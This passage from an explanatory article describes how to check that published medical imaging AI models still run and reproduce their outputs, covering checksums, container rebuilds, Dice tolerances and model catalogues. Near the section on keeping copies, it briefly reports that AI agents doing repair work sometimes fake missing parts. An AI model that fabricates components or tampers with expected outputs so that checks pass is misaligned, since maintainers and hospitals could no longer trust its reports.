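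| Compare with a stored output | Changed preprocessing, wrong weights, library versions that alter results | Errors in the stored output; faults that affect only other kinds of scan |
| Deposit a copy with a DOI | Loss of the original files | Ageing software and hardware |
| Repeat on a schedule | Failures that develop over time | Anything the other steps miss |

### From the link to a clean installation

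Whoever checks the link should be logged out of the hosting site, since a private repository looks normal to its owner. They should then record the commit hash, which identifies one exact state of all the files in Git, the version-tracking system behind GitHub. This is necessary because the link in a paper opens the repository's current version, and its owner may have changed the code since producing the results.

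Software can check thousands of links, but a person has to review the failures. Hicsonmez and colleagues could not download 10,995 of the 42,181 addresses (26%) that their language model had identified as code links in conference papers. Most were unreachable, but some led to other people's tools, which the model had wrongly labelled as the papers' own code.

A working link may still lead to nothing useful. Of the 31,186 repositories that downloaded successfully, 19% contained neither training nor inference code. A program can search for weights by file type and size, but it must also follow links in the README because many authors store weights elsewhere. It may still find the wrong file, such as standard weights, trained on everyday photographs, that the authors used only as a starting point.

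A checksum is a short string that a program calculates from every byte of a file. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters, and changing a single number in a network gives a completely different string. If the owner of a Dropbox folder like the one for *CXR-CVD-Risk* replaced the weights under the same link, anyone with the old checksum could detect the change by comparing checksums. The authors have to publish the checksum of the weights they used in the study to show that the original file was the right one.

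For the build, the checker starts with an empty container or a new virtual machine and follows the authors' instructions exactly. A developer's own computer usually has many packages installed, so the build may work there even if the list of required packages is incomplete. Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, tried to build containers from 2,000 GitHub repositories that included a Dockerfile (the instructions for building a container) and succeeded with only 1,123 (56%). All 2,000 had at least five stars from GitHub users and a Dockerfile that had changed in 2024, so abandoned medical repositories would probably do worse.

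Checksums rarely work for testing whether a rebuilt container matches the original. Solarin built each of the 1,123 containers twice on the same system, and only 30 (2.7%) were identical. Another 209 matched once the timestamps were fixed, but the remaining 79% still differed. Common causes were system logs and leftover temporary files, which would hardly ever change a model's predictions. Checksums are therefore useful for checking stored files and containers, but checking a rebuilt container requires comparing its output with the original's.

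*Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026) distinguishes between a rebuilt container that is identical bit for bit, one that has the same components in the same versions, and one that merely builds. A hospital mainly needs the same predictions, and even an identical container may give slightly different ones on a different graphics card. Two containers may also give exactly the same predictions despite differing in thousands of bytes.

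The sample run should take place offline. Many programs download their weights the first time they start, so a container without them can seem complete until the download link stops working.

### Comparing two outlines

Suppose the model outlines a tumour on a CT scan. Its output is a mask, the set of voxels (three-dimensional pixels) that it assigns to the tumour. The usual measure of agreement between two masks A and B is the Dice score,

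2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|),

where |A| is the number of voxels in A and |A ∩ B| the number in both masks. Identical masks score 1, and masks with no overlap score 0.

If the stored mask has 1,000 voxels, the new one has 990, and they share 985, the score is 2 × 985 / 1,990, or about 0.98995. This is just below a cut-off of 0.99, but most programs would print it as 0.990, so software should apply the cut-off before rounding. One more shared voxel would raise the score to about 0.991.

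These two masks disagree on 20 voxels, of which 15 are only in the stored mask and 5 only in the new one. If d is the number of voxels that belong to just one of the masks, the Dice score equals

1 − d / (|A| + |B|).

At a fixed Dice cut-off, the number of voxels that may differ grows with the size of the structure. Lungs with a volume of 4 litres fill 4 million voxels of one cubic millimetre each. At a cut-off of 0.99, a new mask could omit nearly 80,000 of them, a region the size of a tumour 5 cm across, and still pass. But a new mask of a 50-voxel nodule fails if it omits a single voxel (98/99 = 0.9899). Small structures need a looser cut-off or a limit on the number of voxels that differ, and large ones need a second measure, such as the greatest distance between the two outlines.

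The sample scan also has to contain what the model is meant to detect. If the correct output for a healthy scan is an empty mask, a broken model that always returns an empty mask will match it.

### Setting a tolerance

A tolerance must be wider than the harmless variation between runs and narrower than the smallest change that matters. Developers can measure harmless variation by running the same container several times on one machine and then on other graphics cards, which may round numbers differently. They can see how a real fault changes the output by deliberately introducing one, such as scaling the pixels wrongly or installing an older library.

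In a hypothetical example, a chest X-ray model's risk scores vary by at most 0.00002 between runs, and incorrect scaling shifts them by 0.03. A tolerance of 0.001 would allow the normal variation but catch the scaling error. The developers should set the tolerance before the first real check, because it is easy to widen it afterwards until the model passes.

One team allowed a difference of 0.01 in average AUC for retrained chest X-ray networks, but that tolerance would be far too loose for a rerun of the same weights. The test should also compare scores patient by patient, since an average can hide individual changes. Comparing only the final yes-or-no results is even worse. With a cutoff of 0.5, that comparison would count a harmless change from 0.4999 to 0.5001 as a failure but miss a drop from 0.9 to 0.6.

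### Keeping a copy and checking it again

Zenodo and similar archives give each deposit a DOI, a permanent identifier that the archive can redirect if a file's web address changes. A useful deposit contains the code at the recorded commit, the weights, a lock file, the sample case with its expected output, and the built container. Malka and colleagues warn that containers are large files that someone must archive, that they usually run on only one type of processor, and that outsiders can hardly inspect them for security problems. The deposit should therefore also include the Dockerfile, so that others can see how the container was made and adapt it.

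Authors usually have to deposit their repositories in an archive themselves, because most shared repositories have no licence allowing others to republish them. The deposits also need checking from time to time, since links to archives like Zenodo can fail too.

Maintainers might test links and checksums every month and run the sample case once a year, as well as after any change of graphics card or driver. They can run the stored container to check that the model still works on current machines, and rebuild it from the Dockerfile to check that it can still be updated, for instance to fix a security flaw. AI agents can do much of the repair work, but they sometimes fake missing parts, so the expected output should be stored where they can't read or change it.

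### OpenRad: automatic search and manual flags

The software behind OpenRad, the catalogue of 1,694 radiology papers with public code or models, visited every address it had identified as a code repository and looked for trained weights and demonstrations that users can try. Ten reviewers then checked the entries by hand. Vrettos and colleagues describe the models as ready to use but do not report running any of them.

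The catalogue depends on people to notice later failures. Users can flag an entry with a broken link or outdated dependencies, and the curators take it offline until they review it. In their March 2026 preprint, Vrettos and colleagues mentioned "continuous integrity monitoring". In the May journal version, they dropped that phrase and mentioned only manual checks for keeping the catalogue working.

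Neither version gives a failure rate for links, dependencies or attempts to run the models. The closest figures are for the reviewers' corrections to the catalogue entries, of which 78.5% were minor and 21.5% were major. The major category includes broken links but also missing fields. These percentages are shares of corrections, not of models, so they cannot be converted into a rate of dead links.

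Counting user flags would not give a reliable rate either, because few people report problems. Hicsonmez and colleagues found open complaints about reproducibility in only 4% of the repositories for the 2025 conference papers with public code, yet nearly everyone Simkó and colleagues polled had had trouble with other researchers' code. A share of repositories isn't directly comparable to a share of people, but the gap suggests that most users give up without telling anyone. OpenRad could publish a better measure with little effort by checking all its links every month and reporting the share that fail.

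The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) runs a similar catalogue called ATLAS, in which each model has an index card. The ATLAS website validates the cards that developers submit, but not the models they describe. Only 27 of OpenRad's models had an ATLAS card.

### MHub.ai and the MONAI Model Zoo

MHub.ai covers more of the procedure than OpenRad, but for far fewer models. *MHub.ai* (Nürnberg, Bontempi and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that packages 30 published imaging models in containers, each with the weights, inference code and dependencies. Twenty of the models outline organs or tumours. All 30 accept DICOM, the format hospitals use to store scans, and start with the same command apart from the model's name. In their original form, only 12 of the models had complete documentation, and nine had none.

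Every model comes with a sample input and a reference output, both stored on Zenodo. A test program downloads them, runs the model and compares the new output with the reference. It lists missing and extra files, differences in file size and changed values in tables, and it flags any outlined structure with a Dice score below 0.99. The masks of 1,000 and 990 voxels score slightly below that threshold, so the program would flag them.

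All 30 models passed, but passing was a condition of entry, so this result doesn't show how many published models work. The test would also miss packaging mistakes if contributors produced the reference output with the packaged version of a model, because the same mistakes would appear in both outputs. Comparing the output with results that the original developers had saved would catch these mistakes.

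The MHub.ai team repeats the test before each new build because the containers keep changing. The standard recipe starts from the latest version of a shared base, then fetches the model's code and downloads its weights. Nürnberg and colleagues considered it impractical to freeze the models forever, since they want to keep improving the platform. If a link to the weights stopped working, the next rebuild would fail, but the container already on Docker Hub, a public site for sharing containers, would still hold a copy of the weights.

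Some hospitals will have trouble using the platform. Docker, the program that runs the containers, requires administrator rights to install, and some institutions forbid it. Most of the models also need a graphics card to run at all or at a reasonable speed, and the hospital has to supply the matching drivers.

The Medical Open Network for AI (MONAI), an open-source project for medical imaging software, has a collection of similar size called the *Model Zoo*. It listed 42 entries in June 2026. Two are templates for developers and the other 40 are models, though a few of these are mainly demonstrations, such as one that generates tiny X-rays of hands. Meine and colleagues counted 39 models in May 2025, so the collection has hardly grown.

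Each entry in the catalogue is a versioned bundle of weights, training configuration and inference code, so users don't have to search for the weights or guess which code goes with them. The catalogue lists no reference outputs, so users may have to make their own. Meine and colleagues add that software cannot fully interpret the bundles' descriptions, so a person may have to read them to learn, for instance, that channel 1 of the output is the spleen.

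MONAI also publishes its models on Hugging Face. In June 2026, 39 of its 42 repositories there had not changed for about a year or longer. They may all still work, but only a new test with current software could confirm that. Whether a model runs also depends on the hardware. AMD's *MONAI Model Zoo* (2026) claims that most of the models run on the company's graphics cards without special preparation, but notes that a few are designed for other specific hardware.

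### When authors cannot release the code

Hicsonmez and colleagues propose two lighter checks for papers whose code must stay private. The proposal is for machine learning and computer vision conferences, but medical journals could use it too. Authors would submit the logs of their main experiments and the files needed to recalculate the results. Reviewers would check both, and the conference would publish a rating such as "consistent" or "inconclusive" next to the paper.

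Software keeps a log while a network trains, which includes the size of the dataset, the training settings, the error at each step and the final results. Reviewers can check whether these numbers are consistent. A network that makes E passes through N images in batches of B takes N × E / B steps, so 20 passes through 10,000 images in batches of 50 take 4,000 steps. If the log showed 6,000 steps, that would suggest that the authors had trained on 15,000 images or made 30 passes, and the reviewer could ask which.

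Authors provide the model's predictions, the correct answers and the short program that compares them so that reviewers can recalculate the results. Haibe-Kains and colleagues suggested that Google do something similar. Recalculating the results catches copying errors and faulty formulas. Reviewers who compare the list of cases with the full public dataset can also see whether the authors left out difficult ones.

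Hicsonmez and colleagues timed five experienced reviewers checking code. A short script that used only public libraries took about 5 minutes on average, and a longer one with a custom measure took 45 minutes to an hour. They did not report whether the reviewers would have spotted an error.

One proposal is to make one reviewer per paper responsible for recalculating the results. Without such a duty, reviewers seldom look at code. Hicsonmez and colleagues handled 74 recent conference submissions, of which 16 included code. Only two of the 48 reviews of those 16 papers mentioned the code, and both only praised the authors' effort.

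Dishonest authors can defeat both checks. They can forge the logs or the file of predictions, which is easy with current AI. They can also write a program that recognises each test image by its identifier and looks up the answer. Even genuine logs and predictions may come from a model that saw the test patients during training. Hicsonmez and colleagues accept these weaknesses and argue that forged files would at least make it harder for offenders to claim they were careless.

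The proposed exemption for private data is a bigger problem in medicine because many health papers use private data. A medical journal that copied the rule might excuse a large share of its authors. It could instead ask them for a table of predictions and outcomes, without names or scans. Such a table reveals much less about patients than the original data, and many authors could probably show one to a reviewer in confidence.

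Neither check gives a hospital a model to run. Hicsonmez and colleagues would ideally like authors to upload code, weights and data to a secure independent server that would run everything and report the results, but they think this would cost too much in the near future. Grand Challenge, a website for medical imaging competitions that Meine and colleagues describe, already does a narrower version of this by running submitted algorithms on test scans that participants never see. A company could use such a service to test a finished model without publishing its weights, but only on tasks for which somebody has prepared the scans and the correct answers.

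### What a passed test leaves open

A model that reproduces the stored output for a scan also reproduces any mistakes the original made on it. Nürnberg and colleagues state that their test measures only agreement with the stored output. Measuring accuracy requires comparing the model's output with correct answers for new patients.

They ran three models that outline the lungs on CT scans from 422 lung cancer patients and compared the results with experts' outlines for 303 of the patients. All three models' outlines closely matched the experts', and Dice scores for the left and right lungs differed by at most about 0.01. A hospital would have to repeat the comparison on its own scans.

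The same study shows how little a test on one scan can reveal. The team had experts' outlines of the separate lungs for 309 patients but had to exclude six (1.9%) because the model's image did not match the experts' in position or shape. If a fault affects a share p of all scans, a test on n randomly chosen scans misses it with probability (1 − p)^n. At p = 1.9%, a test on one scan misses the fault 98% of the time, and a test on ten, the number supplied with each PACS-AI container, misses it 82% of the time. A 95% chance of catching it takes about 150 scans.

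Deliberately chosen samples work better than random ones. A set for a chest X-ray model could include images from several makes of machine, a sideways image and an image of a knee. The model should reject the knee image with a clear error message. If it returns a risk score instead, the hospital knows that the model doesn't reliably reject unsuitable images.

Most published models will never be included in collections such as MHub.ai and the MONAI Model Zoo. Together, these two hold at most 70 distinct models, equal to about 4% of the number in OpenRad, which covers only papers that advertised something open. The collections also favour models that were easy enough to package.

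### Who pays for repeated checks

Testing links and checksums costs almost nothing. The main expense is paying someone who can work out why a build has failed. If half of OpenRad's 1,694 models needed an hour of repair each year, that would take about 850 hours, or roughly half a full-time job. The salary would be a small expense for a large publisher or a national research funder, but a large one for the university group that runs the catalogue.

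People who gain little from this work currently do most of it. MHub.ai needs developers or other contributors to package each model, which Nürnberg and colleagues acknowledge is extra effort. OpenRad relies on its users and curators, and Hicsonmez and colleagues would give the job to peer reviewers. Authors would struggle to pay for checks every year because their grants end.

Journals are the natural choice to pay for a full check at publication, since they can hold a paper back until its model runs. TRIPOD-Code could make this check cheaper if the final checklist calls for a sample case and its expected output. Hospitals that use a model have the strongest reason to pay for later checks, as they need to test it after every software update anyway. If they published the results, other users would learn of any failures. Nobody would then recheck the models that no hospital uses, but later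 readers could at least try running a model if its container had been deposited.
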